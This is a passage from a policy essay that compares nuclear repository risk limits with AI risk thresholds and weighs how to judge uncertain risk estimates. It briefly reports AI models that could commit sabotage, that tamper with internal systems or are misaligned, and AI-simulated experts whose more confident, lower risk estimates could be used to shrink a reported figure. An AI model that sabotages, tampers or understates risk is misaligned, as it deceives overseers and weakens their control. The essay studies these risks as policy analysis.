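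The lack of any bound beyond 10 times the release limits is harder to defend. EPA saw no public health benefit in regulating such unlikely releases, and their probabilities are hard to estimate. But the rule already requires DOE to consider events with probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000, so DOE has to estimate probabilities ten times smaller than the rule's lower probability limit of 1 in 1,000. A third point, such as less than one chance in 10,000 of exceeding 100 times the release limits, would have used the same estimates.

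A limit on the mean counts large doses in full, because doubling a dose doubles its contribution to the mean. But an event with a probability just below the screening threshold isn't counted at all, however severe it is. A limit on the mean also allows a small chance of a very large dose. For example, a 0.9 percent chance of 10,000 mrem a year adds 90 mrem to the mean, which is within the million-year limit. Someone who objects to that risk even though its average is acceptable would also want a limit on the probability of high doses.

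### Drilling with a probability, and without one

At WIPP, whether drilling is counted matters more than any screening threshold, because DOE's models project no release unless someone drills. Under section 194.33 of the WIPP criteria, DOE bases the drilling rate on the previous 100 years of drilling in the Delaware Basin. A hole counts as deep if it reaches 2,150 feet, the depth of the repository. DOE must assume that future crews use today's drilling methods.

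EPA treats accidental drilling for resources as the most severe intrusion that DOE has to consider. The rule excludes people who come for the waste itself, even though plutonium might be valuable.

The 1995 panel rejected this approach for Yucca Mountain. Congress had asked whether scientists could predict the probability of human intrusion over 10,000 years, and the panel said they could not. Nobody knows which resources people will discover or value, or whether they will notice a breach and repair it. New methods of looking underground without drilling might make exploratory holes much rarer. The panel also found no basis for predicting how long guards, markers or records would keep people away.

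It recommended instead that DOE calculate the consequences of one assumed intrusion, to see whether the repository could withstand it, and hold the result to the same limit as an undisturbed repository. EPA adopted this idea. DOE must find the earliest time at which a waste package would be so degraded that a drilling crew could go through it without noticing, then calculate the dose from an intrusion at that time.

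In NRC's *Human intrusion scenario*, a crew drills a single hole straight through a waste package and into the aquifer below, using the methods common in the region today for finding ground water. The crew does not seal the hole carefully, and no solid pieces of waste fall down it. DOE counts only the radioactive material that reaches the ground water through the hole.

The Yucca Mountain test requires DOE to treat the intrusion as certain, which avoids inventing a probability for it but makes the test severe in one respect. A dose of 150 mrem would fail even if there were only one chance in 1,000 that anybody would ever drill there. A probability-weighted assessment would add only 0.15 mrem for that intrusion.

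The test is mild in other respects. Its result is the same whether people drill at a site every decade or never, so a site with nothing worth drilling for gains no advantage. The test also ignores cuttings, the waste that the drill brings to the surface, which are the main source of WIPP's calculated release at a probability of 0.1. An average WIPP future has about 11 boreholes through the waste, so a one-hole test there would count roughly a tenth of the cuttings.

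These omissions probably matter little for ground water at Yucca Mountain. DOE once estimated that the earliest unnoticed intrusion would come at least 30,000 years after closure and cause a dose of about 0.002 mrem. If the doses simply added up, 1,000 such holes would give 2 mrem. The estimate does not cover the drilling crew or neighbours exposed to waste on the surface. The panel recognised that an intruder might receive a high dose.

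WIPP's method includes drilling, the most important hazard at a site surrounded by oil and gas wells, and its results change with new evidence. When EPA used a 55 percent higher drilling rate in its 2025 rerun, the calculated release at a probability of 0.1 also rose by 55 percent. A test that assumes a single borehole would have shown no change.

A century of drilling records is not enough to predict what people will do over the following 10,000 years. The drilling rate has more than tripled since 1996, which supports the panel's doubts, but it could just as easily collapse when the oil runs out. The probability that EPA compares with its limit of one in ten is therefore partly a convention. EPA chose an assumption it could apply consistently, and an equally defensible alternative could have changed the result substantially.

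Neither method would work well at the other site. Without a drilling rate, WIPP would pass its release limits almost automatically. At Yucca Mountain, a drilling rate would make the dose depend on a guess about future societies as well as on geology and engineering. DOE's estimate for a single hole suggests that including the rate would hardly change the result.

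## What do AI risk thresholds ask a developer to compare with a limit?

Most AI developers compare a model's abilities with written descriptions of dangerous ones. The repository rules instead require comparing an estimate of harm with a numerical limit. The published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no maximum probability of catastrophe, nor do the European Union's code of practice and California's law on advanced AI. Researchers have begun to calculate probability distributions of AI harm like those from repository assessments, but the distributions are wide and no rule requires their use.

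### Limits on harm and limits on ability

An AI risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which a developer should not proceed. The repository limits have much the same form. An AI threshold might require less than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses the model to start an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. To apply it, a developer has to estimate that chance.

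An AI capability threshold is a specified ability that triggers safeguards if a model has it. Developers use these thresholds in place of direct risk estimates. A typical example is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A developer can test for that ability without forecasting how many people would try to make such a weapon.

For a model's ability to lead to harm, people who want to cause harm need access to the model, some of them have to try, and some attempts have to succeed. Two models with the same ability can therefore pose very different risks, for example if anyone can download one while the other runs behind its developer's filters. A capability threshold covers only the model's ability. A similar EPA rule would have limited how fast a waste canister may corrode instead of the dose to people nearby.

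Some laws also set thresholds for the number of computing operations used to train a model. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most AI-specific thresholds were of this type as of January 2025. They mainly determine which developers a law covers, and a model that exceeds one may still be safe to release.

### The argument in 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed a set of safety commitments. Soon afterward, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) noted that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. As an example of a risk threshold, they suggested a limit on how much an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Since the summit, companies have published frameworks with capability thresholds, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes.

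"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argued that risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what society cares about, but harder to apply, because nobody could estimate AI risk reliably. It recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. It also recommended that regulators look into setting risk thresholds themselves, since a company has little standing to decide how much risk the public should bear.

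Koessler and colleagues also worried that risk thresholds encourage artificially low estimates. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate its risk at just under the limit, and with so little data it can often find defensible inputs that give that result. DOE has a similar incentive at WIPP, but EPA checks DOE's figures by rerunning the models with its own inputs.

Capability thresholds have a similar weakness, because a developer can miss an ability if it doesn't test thoroughly enough. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A regulator would have to check the developer's tests for a capability threshold and its risk model for a risk threshold.

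Developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds without publishing the risk thresholds meant to justify them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as developers' usual way of deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published an authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepts.

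*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes up the proposal from Koessler and colleagues to base misuse thresholds on expected harm. A common measure would let regulators compare companies directly. The proposal covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a person uses the model to do harm, but takes a different approach to the automation of AI research.

### What the EU code requires

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most capable models on the European market. Signing is voluntary, according to *AI Act Documents*, a site that tracks the EU's AI law, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet their obligations under that law. For each large-scale risk, a developer that signs has to:

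- estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in words, as a score or as a probability distribution;
- define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached;
- decide in advance which tiers are acceptable, and apply a safety margin when it judges the model against them.

The Code deals with uncertainty through the safety margin, which has to allow for tests that understate a model's ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. A developer that thinks the danger begins when a model scores 80 percent on some test might act at 60 percent, in case its testers missed something. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, only that it should suit the risk.

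Developers also choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers have to fix their criteria in advance and so cannot loosen them just before a release. But two developers could both follow the Code while one accepts ten times as much risk as the other. EPA, by contrast, set the same limits for everyone, and DOE could not choose how much dose was acceptable.

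### What the companies' frameworks and US laws require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for four situations: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems placed where they could commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For novel weapons, it sets the severity at an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A developer whose model crosses a weapons threshold should make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe, but the policy gives no figure for "significantly". If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year without the model, the phrase could be read as ruling out a rise to 2 in 10,000 or as allowing a rise to 5 in 10,000.

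These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow all of them if other developers do not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company's first policy set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed it to pause if it could not put them in place. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delay in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

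OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for capabilities, High if they significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and Critical if they create a meaningful risk of a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this framework 0 percent on whether it expresses the company's risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", which is close to the language of a risk threshold, but gives no amount.

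California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers choose their own thresholds but must publish how they set them. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act quantifies the harm but not its probability.

Congress has passed no comparable law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlined five principles that one might include: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the general pace of development. The principles do not include a maximum probability of harm.

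The table includes WIPP's release test for comparison.

| Text | Probability | Severity | Period | Statistic for uncertain estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPP release limits | 0.1 and 0.001 | Normalised release above 1 and above 10 | 10,000 years | Mean |
| EU Code | None; the developer sets its own criteria | No figure | None | None, but requires a safety margin |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None ("significantly more likely") | At least as bad as COVID-19, for novel weapons only | None | None |
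| OpenAI, 2025 | None ("meaningful risk") | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None | "Severe scale", no figure | None | "Expected harm", with no method |
| California SB 53 | None ("foreseeable and material") | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | None; counts a single incident | None |

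Several of the AI texts quantify severity, but none quantifies probability, and severity alone does not limit risk. A "material" risk of 50 deaths could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000, and developers and courts could reasonably disagree about which. In its repository rules, EPA kept numerical probabilities even though the NRC had suggested verbal categories.

A threshold that doesn't specify a time period causes a similar problem. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year adds up to about 26 percent over 30 years, if the yearly chance stays the same (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). An AI model may be in use for only a year or two before being replaced, but if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), people can keep using it indefinitely.

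Many developers measure marginal risk, the difference their own model makes compared with some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that they choose different baselines. Suppose ten companies release similar models within a month, and together the models raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by requiring the company to acknowledge a high absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report.

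### When the capability is uncertain too

Anthropic's capability threshold for automated AI research also requires an uncertain forecast, although capability thresholds are supposed to be easier to apply than risk thresholds. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

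Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in effective computing power each year, the threshold is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Nobody can observe what the rate would have been without AI, so the company has to estimate it. The company also has to decide whether what it "expects" is the average forecast, the median forecast or something more cautious, because the policy does not specify.

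In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

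Better access to evidence did not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain how to read it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the judgement. EPA, by contrast, could publish the releases it calculated for WIPP alongside DOE's calculations.

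*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two conclusions that Anthropic reached days later. On 9 November, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. In a share prospectus filed the next day, the company stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both can be true, because the first conclusion is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. The second is much like a performance assessment, since it compares a projection with a limit.

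Anthropic describes the remaining risk in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says that expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is "low", and that one type of undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating for one category from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models. The change shows that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it grew by a tenth or tenfold.

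### Models that produce a distribution

The closest equivalent to a repository assessment is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, starting, as WIPP's analysts did, from Kaplan and Garrick's idea of dividing risk into scenarios. For each kind of attack:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

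They first used case studies and security reports to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimated how AI help would change it. Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises those figures to 60 groups, five attempts, 8 percent and $2.5 million, the expected damage triples to $60 million a year, although none of the four factors has doubled.

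To link the factors to what a model can do, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test AI systems on hacking tasks. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if AI could reliably do tasks of a given difficulty, and gave an interval for each estimate. They did this twice, with a discussion in between. To cover many scenarios, the team had AI models simulate experts, and a human expert checked for implausible values.

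As in a repository assessment, a computer sampled from the ranges. It did so for one expert at a time, and the team pooled the results into one distribution, which includes both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement among them. If all nine experts count equally, one whose estimates are much higher than the rest supplies the top 11 percent of the results and so determines the 95th percentile.

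In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. The estimated risk was significantly higher still if AI could do every task in the benchmarks. The method can't distinguish between models beyond that point, because they would all get the same score and therefore the same estimated risk.

The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, attempts and damage, and less about probabilities, which cannot go above 1. They also disagreed more as the tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models, where a threshold would matter most. The experts simulated by AI models were more confident than the human ones and put the total risk lower, and the gap between their estimates and the humans' grew as the tasks got harder. A developer could therefore lower its risk estimate by replacing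 its human experts with AI models.

A rough calculation shows how wide such a distribution can get. Suppose each of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of ten between its 5th and 95th percentiles, with a log-normal shape. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the damage is uncertain by a factor of 10^√4, or 100. But the errors may be correlated, since an expert who thinks AI helps attackers a great deal will probably give higher estimates for all four factors. If they are perfectly correlated, the damage is uncertain by a factor of 10⁴, or 10,000. By Kocher's formula, the mean would be 2.7 times the median in the first case and about 50 times in the second.

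Other researchers skip the model and ask for the probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports two sets of forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. One comes from four leading AI models, summarised by their median, and the other from a panel of human experts who answered a similar question a few months earlier:

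| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. This range shows how much the models disagree, but all four could be wrong in the same direction, as 300 runs of one faulty repository model would be. Unlike the texts in force, these forecasts include a probability, a severity and a period, so a regulator could compare them with a limit. A limit of 5 percent by 2050 would fall between the experts' figure and the AI models' figure.

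The institute also asked how the risk depends on capability. It had the AI models forecast the top score on an index of AI ability six months ahead, then estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 assuming a score at the 75th percentile of their forecast. The estimated probability rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent. Developers would need such estimates for much more specific abilities to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold.

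### Should numbers this uncertain decide anything?

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, because the field is so new. There is a good case for keeping such numbers out of decisions altogether. WIPP's analysts have a century of drilling records, but there is no record of AI-caused catastrophes, so nobody can check whether an estimate of 1 in 1,000 a year should have been 1 in 50. People may also trust a developer's published figure more than the evidence justifies.

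Amodei objects to a related idea, that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models. He is right, but this doesn't rule out using estimates. The dose from Yucca Mountain also depended on DOE's choices, such as the design of the waste packages, and DOE calculated it for the design it proposed. An AI developer could likewise estimate the risk of a particular model with particular safeguards, and recalculate it if either changed.

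The main reply to the sceptics is that a developer that releases a model has treated the risk as acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a figure. If it calls the risk "low", two reviewers can agree even though one takes that to mean 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 2,000. Murray and colleagues argue that experts can see exactly where they disagree when they use numbers, and that a developer that never measures risk cannot know how much its safeguards reduce that risk or whether they are enough.

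Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The comparison shows that institutions can work with estimates of rare disasters. But a poor estimate does more damage when a developer uses it to decide whether to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back the way an insurer can correct a bad price at the next renewal.

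How much the uncertainty matters depends on where the limit falls. If every defensible set of inputs puts a risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year, and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the developer can go ahead without settling which inputs are right, as EPA did with plutonium chemistry at WIPP. If the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, compliance depends on how the rule treats the uncertainty. A capability threshold has the same problem, because someone still has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and that decision depends on the same uncertain estimate of what people would do with them.

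## Which statistic could decide whether an uncertain AI risk estimate passes a threshold?

In an invented case, a regulator allows the release of an AI model only if the chance that it causes a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) a year. Five assessors study the model separately and put that chance at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The regulator has no reason to trust any one of them more than the others.

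| Statistic | Value | Against a limit of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10⁻⁴ | passes, at a tenth of the limit |
| Mean | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | fails, at about twice the limit |
| 95th percentile | 10⁻² | fails, at ten times the limit |

The mean of the five estimates is (0.000001 + 0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.01) ÷ 5, or about 0.0022. Each assessor makes up a fifth of the panel, so every percentile above the 80th equals the highest estimate, 0.01.

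The most worried assessor's estimate accounts for 90 percent of the mean. If that assessor lowered that estimate from 0.01 to 0.0038, the mean would be low enough to pass. The median would stay at 10⁻⁴ even if the same assessor thought a catastrophe was certain.

### Surveys in which the mean and the median disagree

Real panels can be just as divided. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared two sets of answers to the same question, which asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power:

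| Who answered | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The language models' median risk estimate is twice the researchers', but the researchers' mean estimate is higher. If a regulator set a limit of 12 percent, the researchers' answers would pass on the median and fail on the mean, while the models' answers would pass on both.

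The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably echo what people have written.

The researchers' answers come from a 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The answers are now three years old, which is a long time in this field. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran the survey again in 2024, but Kauk still had to use the 2023 answers.

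The same survey also asked everyone how likely it was that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly in the long run, for example through human extinction. The median was again 5 percent, but the mean was 9 percent instead of 16.2 percent. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean answer fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median stayed at 5 percent, so a regulator who watched only the median would have seen no change.

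However, neither the median nor any other statistic corrects for the effect of a question's wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to two similar questions about when AI will match human workers, whose median answers were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

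Newer panels tend to report one statistic or the other. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians from a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the institute asked about slow and rapid AI progress separately:

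| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By contrast, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report mean estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years, assuming no new precautions, was at least 10 percent. The highest mean was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and harms such as the collapse of democracy.

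The two panels' estimates look far apart. The institute's median expert put the chance of a major event by 2031 at one in four, given that one happens at all. Multiplying that by the 62 percent chance that one happens at all gives about 15 percent for all causes combined, and 50 deaths would be enough for an event to count as major. Saeri and colleagues' figure is higher, though it covers only one kind of risk and an outcome that is worse in most respects. Some of the gap must come from the difference between means and medians, and some from the intangible harms, but the published headline figures don't show how much each contributes.

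### What researchers have proposed for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects numerical limits from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain, a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ a year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. Using two limits would not help with the five assessors, whose estimates range from the lower limit to 100 times the upper one.

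Koessler and colleagues say that anyone setting a threshold must choose how to treat uncertainty, but they do not choose a statistic. They advise treating a risk estimate as only one of several considerations in a decision. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* also recommends basing thresholds on measurable probabilities, and describes how to develop such thresholds instead of proposing a limit.

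*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* comes closest to a repository rule, because it measures misuse by expected harm, which is a mean. In its worked example, a model can carry out a complete cyberattack on a company network. To keep the expected extra damage under $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5 percent of what it would be if anyone could use the model online. That implies about $67 billion a year in expected extra damage if access were open.

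The inputs are the authors' own illustrative guesses, and the result scales with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Extra damage with open access would therefore be between about $13 billion and $133 billion. That whole range is above the $1 billion threshold, so for this uncertainty the verdict would be the same using the mean, the median or any high percentile. If the developer gives access only to vetted customers, the verdict depends on the guesses, so the choice of statistic matters.

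The same proposal includes a capability trigger that handles doubt in the opposite way from WIPP. A model triggers stronger safeguards if it can complete a 32-step simulated attack at a fixed computing budget. The trigger requires a lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But the proposal uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so it adds no protection against a lucky run. One success in ten trials gives a bound of about 0.0025, which is enough to trigger the safeguards.

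More importantly, a threshold based on a lower bound triggers safeguards only when danger is proven, whereas DOE has to prove safety by showing that an upper bound on WIPP's releases is under the limit. A model that fails all ten trials does not trigger the safeguards, yet its true completion rate could be as high as 26 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/10), at 95 percent confidence). To show that the rate is below 5 percent, a developer would need 59 trials without a success, by the same calculation that gives WIPP its 299 curves.

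None of these three works proposes using a median, a high percentile or two points on a curve to decide whether to release an AI model. Those tests come from the repository rules, and applying them to AI is extrapolation.

### A limit on the mean

If the regulator thinks the five assessors equally likely to be right, it should put the chance of a catastrophe at the mean of their estimates, 0.0022 a year. Of these statistics, only the mean adds up correctly across decisions. If the regulator approved 100 models with estimates like these, it should expect 0.22 catastrophes a year among them, but going by the median it would expect 0.01.

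If the mean decides, one person can block a release. On a panel of five with a limit of 0.001, anyone who says more than 0.005 makes the mean fail, whatever the other four say. Many people will find it unreasonable to stop a useful product because of one outlier, and this is the best argument against the mean. EPA made much the same complaint about Yucca Mountain, and David Kocher answered that the regulator should examine the highest projections. His answer works better for AI, because an assessor's high estimate usually depends on some step, such as whether the model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. Testers can often check that in weeks, whereas nobody can check what a waste package will look like in 300,000 years.

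The regulator also needs to control who sits on the panel. A developer that could appoint extra assessors would need only seven who think the risk negligible:

0.0111 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.0009

The mean would then pass, although nobody had learned anything about the model.

A more confident estimate can also have a lower mean. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* studied nine kinds of cyberattack, using AI models in place of most of the experts. In two of the nine scenarios, the calculated risk was lower with AI help than without it, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones they started from. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the median stays the same.

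In the ransomware scenario, which nine human experts assessed, the upper tail pulled the mean risk above the 75th percentile. EPA's capped mean of 2006 would therefore have used the 75th percentile instead.

A confidence interval around a panel's mean shows how much the mean would vary with a different draw of similar experts, not how wrong the panel could be. WIPP's 95 percent confidence level similarly covers only the random sampling of inputs. For AI with dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues give a mean of 21.5 percent with an interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent, and they say their numbers describe "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

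### A limit on the median or on a pooled estimate

The median limits how much one expert's mistake can affect a decision. One of the nine human experts gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. Neither error would move the median of nine answers very far.

The median also needs the least evidence, since a regulator only has to know which side of the limit most assessors are on. This is a weakness in a safety test, because a developer has to persuade only three of the five assessors, and the model would pass even if the other two were certain of disaster.

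Forecasters often prefer to combine estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). For n estimates:

pooled odds = ⁿ√(odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, considers two experts who give probabilities of 1 percent and 10 percent. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, is about 1 to 30, or 3.2 percent. The essay recommends the plain average instead, which is 5.5 percent. For the five assessors, the geometric method gives almost exactly the median, 10⁻⁴, because their estimates are evenly spaced in powers of ten.

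The geometric method has respectable theoretical support. Ideally, a pooled probability would match what a perfectly rational person would conclude after hearing all the opinions and treating each as evidence. According to *Support for Geometric Pooling*, a weighted arithmetic average that gives every expert some weight cannot do this, except in trivial cases, even if all the experts started from the same beliefs. Nobody has proved a similar result against geometric pooling.

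But a forecaster who wants good scores on a long list of questions has a different problem from a regulator who has to limit harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard that prevents it costs $1 billion a year. With the geometric estimate of 10⁻⁴, the expected loss is $0.1 billion a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. With the mean, the expected loss is $2.2 billion a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. If the assessors are equally likely to be right, the calculation using the mean is correct.

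The geometric method is also the easiest to manipulate. If the assessor with the lowest estimate gives 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶, the pooled estimate falls a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, while the mean hardly changes. A single answer of zero makes the pooled estimate zero. The researchers in Kauk's comparison gave answers from 0 to 100 percent, and the formula fails when both extremes are present because it multiplies zero by infinity. EPA rejected the geometric mean for Yucca Mountain because of the same problem with zeros.

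*Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, also covers imprecise probabilities, in which the group keeps a set of probabilities instead of merging them into one. For the five assessors, that could mean a range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻². The range preserves their disagreement, but the limit lies inside it, so the regulator can't decide whether the estimate passes unless the rule specifies what to do in that case.

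### A limit at a high percentile

A regulator might instead require the 95th percentile of the estimates to be under the limit. This protects people if the pessimists turn out to be right, and it makes the developer responsible for removing doubt.

The regulator would need a large panel to estimate the 95th percentile. With five assessors, it is just the highest estimate. If assessors were independent random draws from all qualified experts, 59 of them would be needed for a 95 percent chance that at least one estimate lies above the true 95th percentile. For the ransomware scenario, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted, which would give a chance of about 37 percent (1 − 0.95⁹). Their study also took weeks or months of each expert's time, so a panel of 59 for every new model seems impractical.

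Asking AI models instead of researchers would be cheaper, but Kauk's figures show that it could change the verdict. The 95th percentile of the researchers' answers is 70 percent, and that of the language models' answers is 15.8 percent. With a limit of 20 percent on the 95th percentile, a technology would fail on the researchers' estimates and pass on the models'. With a limit of 7 percent on the median, it would pass on the researchers' estimates and fail on the models'. Newer language models also agree with each other more closely. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. A panel of AI models would therefore probably do better on a 95th percentile test each year, even if its typical estimate stayed the same.

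Several rounds of discussion can have a similar effect. Saeri and colleagues used them because they help experts correct misunderstandings. But they can also bring experts' estimates closer together because people don't like to be outliers, and on a percentile test that would count as a safety improvement.

A percentile limit may also be impossible to meet for the worst outcomes. If one expert in 20 puts the risk of human extinction at 70 percent or more, the 95th percentile would exceed any limit the public would accept, and the rule would amount to a ban. A society might reasonably choose a ban, but it should do so openly and not as a side effect of choosing a statistic.

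### Limits at two points on a curve

WIPP's release test sets one probability for moderate releases and a much smaller one for large releases. An AI version could use deaths. Suppose the regulator requires less than 1 chance in 100 a year that a model causes more than 50 deaths, and less than 1 in 1,000 that it causes more than a million. The five assessors now each give two probabilities:

| Assessor | More than 50 deaths | More than 1 million deaths |
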